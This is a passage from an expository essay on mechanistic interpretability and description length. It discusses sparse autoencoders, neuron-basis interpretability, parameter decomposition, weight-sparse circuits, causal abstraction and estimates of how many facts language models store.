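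However, a dictionary only needs entries for activity that occurs. With a billion tokens of data, identifying one entry takes 30 bits and its strength takes 7, so describing the activity with the extreme dictionary would take only 37 bits per token. The argument against it has to include the size of the dictionary itself. Each entry takes 5,376 bits and there is one entry per token, so the total is over 5,400 bits per token. The ordinary dictionary of 25,000 entries takes 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token over the same data. Ayonrinde and colleagues treat the dictionary as a fixed number of bits that becomes negligible with enough data, but this is true only if the dictionary doesn't grow with the data.

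The sparsest description can also differ from the shortest by a single item. Suppose two concepts, A and B, are each present in 10 percent of inputs. An SAE can have one item for each concept, or three items: "A alone", "B alone" and "both". The table gives the description length when the sender encodes each item separately and ignores its strength.

| How often A and B occur together | Items in the dictionary | Active items per 1,000 inputs | Bits per 1,000 inputs |
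|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of inputs, as chance predicts | A, B | 200 | 938 |
| 1 percent of inputs, as chance predicts | A alone, B alone, both | 190 | 954 |
| 9 percent of inputs | A, B | 200 | 938 |
| 9 percent of inputs | A alone, B alone, both | 110 | 598 |

Sparsity always favours splitting, whereas description length favours it only when A and B occur together often enough to justify a separate entry for the combination. One SAE in earlier research learned dozens of features for the letter "P" in different contexts, and limiting the description's length in bits could discourage such splitting.

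Description length and sparsity also give different results for hierarchies. Since every bird is an animal, a sender can first say whether an animal is present and, only if one is, whether it is a bird. This always takes fewer bits than using separate items for "bird" and "any other animal", but it never improves sparsity, because a bird now activates two items instead of one.

### Items that people can study separately

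Short messages are not enough for Ayonrinde and colleagues, who also want to be able to understand each item without knowing which others are active. They call this condition independent additivity. If z is the list of active items and e(z) is its explanation, then

e(z) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + … ,

where each zᵢ is one item. For explanations in words, adding can simply mean listing, as when "big", "blue" and "ball" combine into "big blue ball". Without this condition, a reader might have to study combinations, and 25,000 items form more than 312 million pairs.

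An ordinary SAE meets the condition because its decoder, the part that rebuilds the activity, adds a fixed pattern for each active item. Hierarchies like the one for birds and animals meet it too, since a reader can study each family of items separately. A decoder that combined items in more complicated ways might produce shorter messages, but Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude it. They minimise length only among explanations that a person could read item by item.

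The condition applies only to the decoder. Later layers of the network can respond to two items together in a way that they don't respond to either alone, so someone who understands every item may still be unable to predict the output.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their measure on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by comparing SAEs of different widths with the same reconstruction error. The features of the narrow SAEs were small fragments of digits, and each image needed many of them. The features of the widest SAE were nearly complete digits, and identifying the active ones took up much of the description. An SAE of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

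These SAEs compressed images, not a network's activity, and the researchers themselves judged strokes to be the most meaningful parts. The method also requires training many SAEs and then choosing one, which takes a lot of compute for large models.

### Whether neurons are already a good dictionary

A learned dictionary is worth sending only if it improves on the network's own neurons. Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an early image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

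Several studies from 2026 question how much a learned dictionary helps. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as SAEs do. Anyone who has the network already has its neurons, so describing its activity in terms of neurons doesn't require transmitting a dictionary.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of the early research used InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design. Later improvements to the design made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in the network's size or training data. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent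 of neurons in language models have one main job, if one counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, activates for both a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. A list of the inputs that activate it looks incoherent, but "adds the name John" describes its effect in four words. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, but these generally represented related concepts.

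Short descriptions of each neuron can add up to a long description of the model. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons. If ten words were enough for each, someone reading at 238 words a minute would need 13 days without a break to read the descriptions, and would still not know how the neurons interact.

The number of neurons that matter on one token is smaller. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, concisely describable and predictable. The model tested selects a few blocks of neurons, called experts, for each token. Keeping only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's selected experts raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9 percent. At 8 bits per strength, the formula for SAEs gives 6,400 bits for those 320 neurons, while listing the strengths of all 4,096 takes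 32,768 bits.

That result came from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. The largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token, because it has far more neurons in total. Larger models therefore use a smaller share of their neurons but take longer to describe.

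### Splitting up the weights

A network's weights determine how it computes its activity. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights into components, only a few of which matter on any one input. Attribution-based parameter decomposition introduced the idea in 2025, but each of its components was as large as the whole network, so it needed a lot of computing resources. Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, used much smaller components and trained a second network to predict which ones matter on each input. It checked these predictions by weakening the other components by random amounts. Both methods were mainly for toy models.

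Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They want components to meet four conditions:

- Together, they add up to the network's weights.
- As few as possible matter on any one input.
- On each input, the ones that matter are enough to produce the network's output, whichever of the others are also present.
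- Each does as little computation as possible.

Without the last condition, the whole network could count as one component. To keep components simple, Bushnaq and colleagues build them from pieces that each affect one weight matrix, a grid of weights connecting one layer of units to another. Each piece detects one pattern in the incoming activity and adds one pattern to the outgoing activity. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 numbers, but a piece of it needs only 1,536, with 768 for each pattern.

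Bushnaq and colleagues found that even a piece of this form sometimes did two unrelated jobs, one when the incoming pattern was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. They therefore added a penalty for pieces that matter on many inputs, which encourages the method to separate such jobs.

The method split about 28 million of the model's 67 million weights, because it left out those that convert tokens to and from the model's internal activity. It produced 9,972 pieces that were ever important, and 205 of them mattered on an average token. Some had clear roles. For example, two pieces in the second layer together detect "it" followed by a form of "to be".

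Identifying the 205 pieces for one token out of 9,972 takes about 1,440 bits, but describing the pieces themselves takes far more. Each piece has between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix. The 205 pieces for one token therefore contain about 300,000 to 800,000 numbers, and all 9,972 contain between 15 and 38 million, roughly as many as the weights they replace. Decomposition shortens the account of each input but doesn't necessarily shorten that of the whole network.

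### The lookup table that passes most of the tests

Bushnaq and colleagues justify the requirement that components work "whichever of the others are also present" by describing a decomposition that would otherwise pass. It has one component for each input x in the training data, which produces the network's output on x and is declared to matter only on x. One more component, declared never to matter, makes up the difference between the sum of the others and the network's weights.

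These components add up to the weights, and only one matters on each input, which is the best possible score for sparsity. If we switch off all the components that supposedly don't matter, the output is exactly right. But the decomposition is only a table of the training data. For the lender's network, it would have a separate component for each past applicant, and we could learn nothing from it about the next one.

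The stricter requirement excludes the table. If the component for one applicant doesn't matter for another, leaving it fully or partly on shouldn't change the second applicant's result. Components invented separately for each applicant would almost certainly interfere with one another. The requirement also exposes two components that cancel out, because removing both changes nothing but removing only one changes the result.

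It also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the network on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should still give the right output on both. In principle, someone could start with single inputs and build up to an account of the whole network.

There are far too many combinations to test them all, so Bushnaq and colleagues use an adversary. It adjusts, step by step, how much of each supposedly unimportant piece to keep, in order to change the output as much as possible. They measure the change by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

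| Adversarial steps | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If these figures are in natural-logarithm units, as is usual, a divergence of 0.83 means that the altered model typically gives the tokens chosen by the original model a bit less than half their original probability. A divergence of 40.2 means that it typically makes them about 10¹⁷ times less probable. So after 320 steps, the adversary can ruin the model's predictions by changing only parts that supposedly don't matter.

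Even without an adversary, keeping only the pieces with any importance on each token raises the model's prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the same as the original model's loss after 12 percent of its training.

But perfect robustness may be the wrong goal. An adversary can combine many tiny, accidental effects that would almost never line up in practice, much as worst-case noise ruined the short proofs of accuracy. Including all these effects would make the explanation much longer for little gain. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring robustness only to changes that someone might realistically make to the model. They don't know how much robustness is needed to combine explanations reliably.

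They also acknowledge limits in their measure of simplicity. It uses the number and form of the pieces as stand-ins for the complexity of the computation, and they write that "we lack a principled, general-purpose measure" of how simple a piece is computationally. A list of important pieces doesn't explain what happens when their effects meet at a neuron, where the response is not a simple sum. Two inputs could use the same number of pieces but combine them in ways that differ greatly in difficulty.

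### Counting the connections in a circuit

Another approach is to train the network so that its computation is easier to trace. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

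They measured interpretability on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do the task to a fixed standard when every unit outside it was held at its average activity. They measured the length of the explanation as the number of connections in the circuit, averaged over the tasks. At equal prediction loss on ordinary code, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in standard, dense models.

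One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 units and nine connections. An early layer produces one signal that indicates an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the answer.

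To close nested lists, the model uses a circuit that estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. A very long list should therefore dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. When tested, the complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The explanation correctly predicted failures outside the examples used to find it, which is stronger evidence than a good match on those examples.

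Gao and colleagues nevertheless call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". They chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The parts of the quotation circuit have 41 connections in the network, including the nine that make up the circuit, whereas the main parts of the bracket circuit have 283. They thought the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task to guide them.

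The number of connections also differs from description length in bits. Enlarging a network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it more capable and its circuits easier to read. But by this measure the description of the whole network became longer, because a larger network has more places where those weights could be, so their positions take more bits to specify. Doubling the number of places adds about one bit per nonzero weight.

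*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) looks for the meaning of single weights. It finds one for a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, but not in dense models.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable systems. A small circuit in a sparse model also doesn't explain a dense model already in use. To begin addressing this, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a way to translate between their activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark.

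### When every algorithm fits

Such translations can be too powerful. Suppose one researcher thinks a network computes parity by keeping track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, and another thinks it counts all the 1s and then divides by two. To decide who is right, they need to match each algorithm's steps to activity inside the network.

Causal abstraction is a common way to test such a match. A researcher first chooses an alignment map, a reversible function that translates the network's activity into the algorithm's intermediate values. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, copies one of these values from the second run into the first, and translates it back into activity. The network passes if it gives the output that the algorithm would give after the same swap, and the share of swaps it passes is its interchange intervention accuracy.

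Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
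- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task passes the test perfectly, so both researchers' accounts of parity would pass. The activity at each layer identifies the input, so the map can compute the algorithm's intermediate values. After a swap, the map can produce activity that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. Because the map can carry out the algorithm itself, passing the test reveals nothing about how the network performs the task.

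The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues found similar results in experiments on networks that don't. In one task, a language model reads a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and must name the recipient. With a complicated enough map, a simple algorithm for the task perfectly matched models with random weights. It also matched trained models too small to learn the task, though less well.

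Simpler maps were more informative. For a model with 410 million weights, a map with eight layers gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers reached that accuracy only later in training, and linear maps, which can only rotate the activity, came close only once training had finished. So even when a good match is uninformative about the network, we can learn something from how complex a map it required.

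Anyone who claims that an explanation is mechanistically faithful should therefore state how complex a map the claim relies on. Allowing only linear maps is a common solution, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. They also point out that their theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

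### Representation cost and interpretation cost

Gauderis and colleagues include the translation in the length of the explanation. They represent a model M as a diagram of components joined by wires, and divide the length of its explanation into two costs:

L(M) = L_rep(M) + L_int(M).

The representation cost, L_rep, is the number of bits needed to describe the wiring and what each component computes. The interpretation cost, L_int, is the number of bits needed to relate the components to ideas the reader already has. An algorithm that fits only with a complicated alignment map would have a high interpretation cost, so it would no longer look like a short explanation. The total, called the compositional description length, is a proven upper bound on the length of the shortest version of the explanation.

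They also require the explanation of each component to be detailed enough to reconstruct what it does to within a chosen error. Otherwise, someone could label every component "a mathematical function", which is true but useless.

A worked example is a linear classifier that takes 64 numbers and scores two animals and two colours. Each weight takes 8 bits to describe, and each component or wire takes 16. Describing the classifier as a single component with all 256 weights takes 2,096 bits. A diagram with separate components for the animal and colour scores takes 1,824 bits if some animal information still reaches the colour component, and 1,744 bits if that unnecessary connection is removed.

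The diagram can be shorter still. The animal score passes through two linear steps with 136 weights in total, and a single linear step with 64 weights can do the same calculation. Merging the two steps reduces the description length to 1,136 bits. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of any particular diagram is only an upper limit on the shortest possible length, because someone may find a shorter diagram.

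Restructuring a model M into an equivalent model M′ can lower one cost and raise the other. Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion states that M′ has an explanation at least as short as M's exactly when

L_rep(M) − L_rep(M′) ≥ L_int(M′) − L_int(M).

The bits saved in describing the model must at least equal the extra bits needed to interpret it. This condition follows from the definition of the total, but it is hard to apply. Although L_rep can be calculated from the model, L_int depends on the reader, and nobody has a general way to measure it.

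### The assumption about human readers

Gauderis and colleagues assume that whenever the code used for the representation cost gives one model a description no longer than another's, the first model is also at least as easy to interpret. They call such a code comonotonic. Under this assumption, any restructuring that shortens the representation can't raise the interpretation cost, so they can conclude that it meets the parsimony criterion without measuring that cost.

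The link to human understanding depends entirely on this assumption. The proof is valid, but it can't establish whether a particular code is comonotonic for a particular reader. Gauderis and colleagues say the code in their own worked example isn't comonotonic. For that example, they argue separately that cutting the unnecessary connection doesn't make the classifier harder to interpret, which is plausible for such a small diagram.

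They hope that suitable codes exist because of a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi called explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence within some class of explanatory complexity. The weak form changes "everything" to "most". People may need time, good explanations and tools such as external memory. The conjecture would fail if models relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no explanation could translate into terms people understand.

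Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the weak form of the conjecture necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, but they offer no arguments that it is true. They also don't define the classes of explanatory complexity or say how to measure "most" of a model's behaviour. Gauderis and colleagues' formal results don't require the conjecture to be true. If a model's components have no simple interpretation, a code that accurately reflected ease of interpretation would not shorten their descriptions.

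They argue separately that diagrams need not become unmanageably large. Any function that a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into parts that each depend on only a few variables, and the number of parts grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. But polynomial growth can still produce enormous diagrams. If the number of parts grew with the square of the number of inputs, a diagram with 1,000 inputs could have a million parts.

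Researchers could test whether a code is comonotonic by measuring how hard its descriptions are for people to interpret. For example, they could give one group the 1,824-bit diagram of the classifier and another group the 1,744-bit one, then compare how long each group takes to learn to predict the classifier's outputs. If people consistently took longer with the shorter diagram, the code would be a poor guide to interpretability for those readers, even if it compressed the model well.

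## Arguments over whether capable policies have short descriptions

Better ways of dividing a network can shorten its explanation, but not below L_min, the minimum length needed to explain the model's behaviour. Nobody knows L_min for a highly capable model. Counting arguments can't determine it for a particular trained network, so researchers argue indirectly from what prediction requires, how much networks store, how training works and what policies seem to aim at.

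Two claims in this debate are easy to confuse. The first is that some policy with a short description does a task well, and the second is that the policy training produced has a short description. A short program that played Go as well as a trained network would prove the first claim for Go, but it wouldn't explain the network if it chose different moves.

### Predictors that can learn anything

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that very general predictors can't be simple. The theorem concerns endless sequences of 0s and 1s that some program generates. K(ω) is the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence ω. A predictor p is a program that reads the symbols so far and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. The theorem states that

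if p learns every sequence ω with K(ω) ≤ n, then K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that depends on the programming language but not on n or p.

To prove this, take any predictor p and write a program that runs p, outputs the opposite of its guess, adds that symbol to the sequence and repeats. For example, if p always guesses that the last symbol will recur, the program's output alternates between 0 and 1. Because p is wrong about every symbol, it never learns the sequence. But the program consists of p and a few extra instructions, so the K of its output is at most K(p) + c. If K(p) + c were n or less, p would have to learn the sequence, so K(p) must be greater than n − c. Legg also describes a predictor of about n bits that does learn all these sequences, so the limit is nearly exact.

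To conclude that capable AI systems are complex, we must also assume that a capable system has to learn every sequence up to some high complexity. A system built for one world only has to learn the sequences that world produces, and these may be far easier. A predictor that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence of a billion random bits followed by 0s forever, even though the K of that sequence is about a billion. Legg also proves that a single short predictor learns every sequence whose nth symbol, from some point on, takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. This limit exceeds 10³⁰ steps by the hundredth symbol and keeps doubling, so a predictor needs to be long only to learn sequences that no physical process could keep generating.

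That short predictor is useless in practice. After 100 symbols, it needs about 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the next one, because it tries every program of up to 100 bits. As with perfect chess, the description is short only because it leaves much of the computation to the user. Legg points out that the theorem still holds if complexity includes computing time, because reversing a guess takes very little time. So if a predictor learns the output of every program of up to n bits that runs about as fast as it does, it must be about n bits long itself.

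Even this version requires the predictor to learn everything in a very broad class. The sequence that defeats p is constructed using a copy of p. A weather forecaster never faces such a sequence, because the weather doesn't depend on the forecast. A spam filter might face one if spammers obtain a copy and rewrite their messages until the filter lets them through.

The theorem also limits a predictor's length only before the predictor has seen any data. A short learning program can build up a very long record of what it has learned, and a trained network contains that record.

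### Facts that a model has to store

Nobody can use general principles to work out the year an obscure university opened. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that specifying such a year takes about 9 bits, even if we know that it falls between 1500 and 2025. An explanation that predicts a model's answers to questions about such facts must contain the answers or refer to a source that does. If capable models store many of these facts, a complete explanation of their behaviour must be long.

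Researchers measure how much a network can store by training it on invented or random data, which it can only memorise. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) used biographies of invented people with randomly chosen birthdays, universities and employers. The models stored about 2 bits per weight after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on random strings and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

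Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, looked for the smallest network that could recall every fact in a random set. For sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, the smallest networks stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits per weight in small networks trained on random labels.

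The table applies each measurement to a model with 8 billion weights, the size of one version of Llama 3. It also shows how long someone would take to read the total at 4 billion bits a year, the rate for reading English day and night.

| Measurement | Bits per weight | Total for 8 billion weights | Years to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 29 billion bits | 7 |
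| Random facts (Basareh and colleagues) | about 2.1 | 17 billion bits | 4 |
| Biographies, 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 16 billion bits | 4 |
| Biographies, 100 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 8 billion bits | 2 |
| Random labels (Song and Ye) | 0.785 | 6 billion bits | 1.6 |

These totals are estimates of capacity, most of them extrapolated from much smaller networks, and a real model may store far fewer facts. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven eighths of the training text was junk, and the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. But even a hundredth of the smallest total would take more than five days to read without a break.

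Li found that models in use also need space for facts. Li asked 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights, up to 1,400 questions about facts of varying obscurity. The number of weights, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 91 percent of the variation in their scores. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although they are much better at reasoning. Li concludes that better designs and training can compress skills such as reasoning, but not facts.

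### A short algorithm with a long table

A model that contains many facts may still be easy to understand. A telephone directory is long, but anyone who knows how to look up a name understands how it works. If a capable model consists of a short algorithm and a long table, an explanation could describe the algorithm in full and only summarize what the table contains.

The smallest networks that Basareh and colleagues found come close to this arrangement. For 49,920 facts, 4,617 weights did the processing, while about 316,000 formed a table with one row for each entity or relation in the facts. However, each row is a list of 19 numbers rather than a readable entry. The researchers also found that networks need less space for facts with some structure, such as "if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling".

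Researchers can also build the separation into larger models. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2025) gave a small language model a large bank of extra weights, divided by topic. For each question, the model fetches only the blocks for the most relevant topics. A model with 160 million weights that fetched 18 million more from a bank of 4.6 billion performed about as well as an ordinary model more than twice its size. In another test, a model with 1.4 billion weights gave the correct atomic number for only 17 percent of the least frequently mentioned elements. Adding about 10 percent more weights from a memory bank raised this to 83 percent.

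The blocks in that bank are still unreadable. Limited memory language models (*Co-LMLM*, 2026) instead look up facts in a text database that people can inspect and edit. The original design can only store facts that fit a subject, relation and object pattern. *HRM-Text* (2026) presents further evidence that reasoning doesn't require a vast store of facts. A compact model did well on mathematics tests after training on only 40 billion different tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3.

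Moving the facts elsewhere removes one reason to expect a long explanation, but it doesn't show that the remaining algorithm is short. The 160 million weights in the core of Pouransari and colleagues' model take up 1.28 billion bits at 8 bits each, which would take about four months to read. That is only an upper limit on the core's description length, but nobody has found a description short enough to follow.

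The reader may also have much of the table already. For someone with an encyclopedia, "the model usually gives the encyclopedia's answer if the fact is common on the web" is a short explanation of many answers. Li's finding that larger models know rarer facts supports such a rule. But the rule would be wrong about some individual facts. If it wrongly predicted whether the model knew the answer for 10 percent of a million questions, specifying which predictions were wrong would take about 469,000 bits. An auditor might accept the 10 percent error to avoid listing the exceptions.

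### From a terabyte to a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that compact accounts of a model's inner workings probably don't exist. Their central argument has three premises:

- The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes.
- People can only work with an explanation of about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
- If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, someone could probably build a far smaller and more efficient model that behaved the same way.

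Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a model can be simplified a billionfold, from a terabyte to a kilobyte. But the size of the weights is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest description, as the parity network showed. The second premise is also too strict for a scientist who can study a model for months with notes and software.

The third premise is right about explanations that are complete and quick to use, since a computer could follow such an explanation instead of running the model. It doesn't apply to an explanation of a single behaviour. For example, the circuit of nine connections that closes quotation marks can't replace the network that contains it.

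Models have become much smaller for a given level of ability. Li cites an estimate that capability per weight doubles every three and a half months, so that on some tests a model with 7 billion weights in 2026 matches one with 70 billion in 2023. The older model was evidently larger than those tasks required. But the reduction is only tenfold, and the smaller model is a different policy that does equally well, not a description of the older one.

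Hendrycks and Hiscott also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that if simple rules could recognise a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved long ago. The long failure to find such rules is some evidence that they don't exist. But early researchers had no working system to copy. Someone with a trained network can get its answer for any image and examine the steps behind it, which makes the search easier. Attempts to rewrite trained policies as small programs test whether such rules can be found.

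Compression may also remove the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, contrast two games to explain when this happens. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, even though 255,168 different games are possible. In Go, they argue, any short list of rules leaves out many others that together matter a great deal. Books of advice on Go have never captured how to play at the highest level.

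How serious this is depends on what the explanation is used for. A short explanation can include a list of exceptions where it is unreliable, and an auditor can measure its error on dangerous inputs instead of averaging over all inputs. But if the dangerous cases have little in common, the list of exceptions may be as long as the one the short explanation was supposed to replace.

Hendrycks and Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. They recommend starting from large-scale patterns of activity across many neurons, which researchers can link to traits such as honesty. This approach also relies on short descriptions, but at a higher level, so their argument counts against building explanations from individual parts rather than against short explanations in general.

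Lillicrap and Kording are less hopeful about high-level descriptions of brains. Temperature summarises a gas well because the atoms in a gas are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past. Each brain cell may be different, and its state may depend on events since birth. The weights of a trained network also depend on a long history. But Hendrycks and Hiscott report that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that many details of the weights matter little.

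Sceptics also cite disappointing results. In March 2025, Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after a simple baseline detected harmful intent better than they did. Researchers had earlier spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, but their explanation worked less well after a slight change in the task's format. These failures show that the methods of the time were weak, but they do not rule out better explanations. Gao and colleagues' later account of the bracket circuit did predict mistakes on new inputs, although the network was small and trained to be easy to trace.

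Some critics add that the fastest way to predict a complex system may be to run it. Rule 30 may be such a system, and its 8-bit description doesn't help a reader who lacks the time to run it.

### The training recipe as a description

One argument for short descriptions begins with how short the training code is. Lillicrap and Kording note that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, though after training it has millions of weights. Training also makes random choices, which a single number, the seed, determines. Anyone with the code, the data and the seed can repeat the training and obtain the same weights, provided the hardware performs the arithmetic in the same order. Therefore

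K(weights) ≤ length of the code + length of the seed + K(data) + c.

Lillicrap and Kording draw a different conclusion from the short code. They think trained networks are hard to compress because most of the information in them comes from the world. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, and they could not have derived these facts from a simple principle. They have this kind of knowledge about roughly 30,000 categories of objects.

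The inequality is correct, but the training data can make the recipe on its right-hand side much longer than a plain list of the weights. Llama 3's 8 billion weights take up 128 billion bits at 16 bits each. Its training data contain 15 trillion tokens, or about 240 trillion bits at two bytes per token. Even if compressed to one bit per token, the data would take up 117 times as many bits as the weights.

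The training recipe looks short only if the reader already has the data. "Train this code on that dataset" fits in a sentence, but a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would take a person roughly 100,000 years to read. The full recipe is short when the system generates its own data, as AlphaZero does by playing against itself.

Even then, repeating the training only gives someone who already has the trained model another copy of it. The recipe is more useful for predicting what would happen under different conditions. Lillicrap and Kording value it because people who understand a learning rule can change it and apply it to new problems. Measurements like Allen-Zhu and Li's also let someone who knows how often a fact appears in the training data make a reasonable guess about whether the model will have learned it.

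Such predictions are usually about models in general rather than individual outputs. An auditor of the lender's network would learn from the recipe that the training data included postcodes and that these correlated with income. The auditor would still have to examine the network to find out how much it relies on them.

### Whether training favours simple functions

A trained network might have a short description because training is biased towards simple functions over complex ones that fit the data equally well. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that this bias is strong enough to outweigh the far greater number of complex functions.

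Even before training, a single unit with ten yes-or-no inputs can be more likely to compute some functions than others. Suppose the unit outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero, and each weight is independently equally likely to be positive or negative. The chance that all ten weights are negative is one in 1,024, and the unit then outputs 0 on every input. If coin tosses chose the 1,024 outputs instead, one for each possible input, the chance of getting all 0s would be one in 2¹⁰²⁴.

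But the functions that a network favours don't always have the shortest programs. The same unit can't compute parity with any weights, although a 17-character program can. A network's design therefore influences which functions count as simple, just as the choice of programming language does.

Training sometimes appears to replace a complex solution with a simpler one. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, then much later begins to do well on new ones too. DeMoss and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, found that the network's measured complexity falls during this change. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the fall as the network discarding memorised examples in favour of a more general method.

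Morris and colleagues saw a related pattern in models trained on ordinary text. The models memorised individual passages until they ran out of capacity, then memorised less as they learned patterns that many passages share. One possible reason is that a model without enough room to store each passage separately has to save space by using what the passages have in common.

Whether a network first memorises its training examples or learns a general method depends partly on how fast it can do each, and not only on whether it has room to memorise. Song and Ye trained networks on division modulo a prime number, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Some small networks could have memorised all their training examples but generalised immediately. Song and Ye compared how long a network takes to learn the general method with how long it takes to memorise an equal amount of random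 data. These small networks learned the method faster than they memorised the data. Larger networks memorise more quickly, and they began to memorise first at roughly the size where memorising became the faster of the two.

For the prime 113, the training set has 6,328 examples, and memorising the answers takes about 43,000 bits. At 0.785 bits per weight, that requires about 55,000 weights. The smallest networks that learned the task nearly perfectly had slightly fewer. But the function itself fits in 30 characters of Python, or 240 bits:

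`lambda a,b:a*pow(b,-1,113)%113`

The trained network needed tens of thousands of weights to compute a function that has a very short description. The result is therefore better evidence for short explanations of what a network does than for short explanations of how it does it.

It also comes from a task that has a short rule. A preference for simplicity can only select the simplest function that fits the data, and if the data contain billions of bits of unrelated facts, every function that fits them is complex. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), which studies SGD, the standard training procedure, cautions that a preference for simple functions may help on structured data but will probably do harm on more random data. The preference gives some reason to expect a language model's reasoning to be simpler than its number of weights suggests, but not to expect the complete model to have a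 short description.

### Describing a policy by its goal

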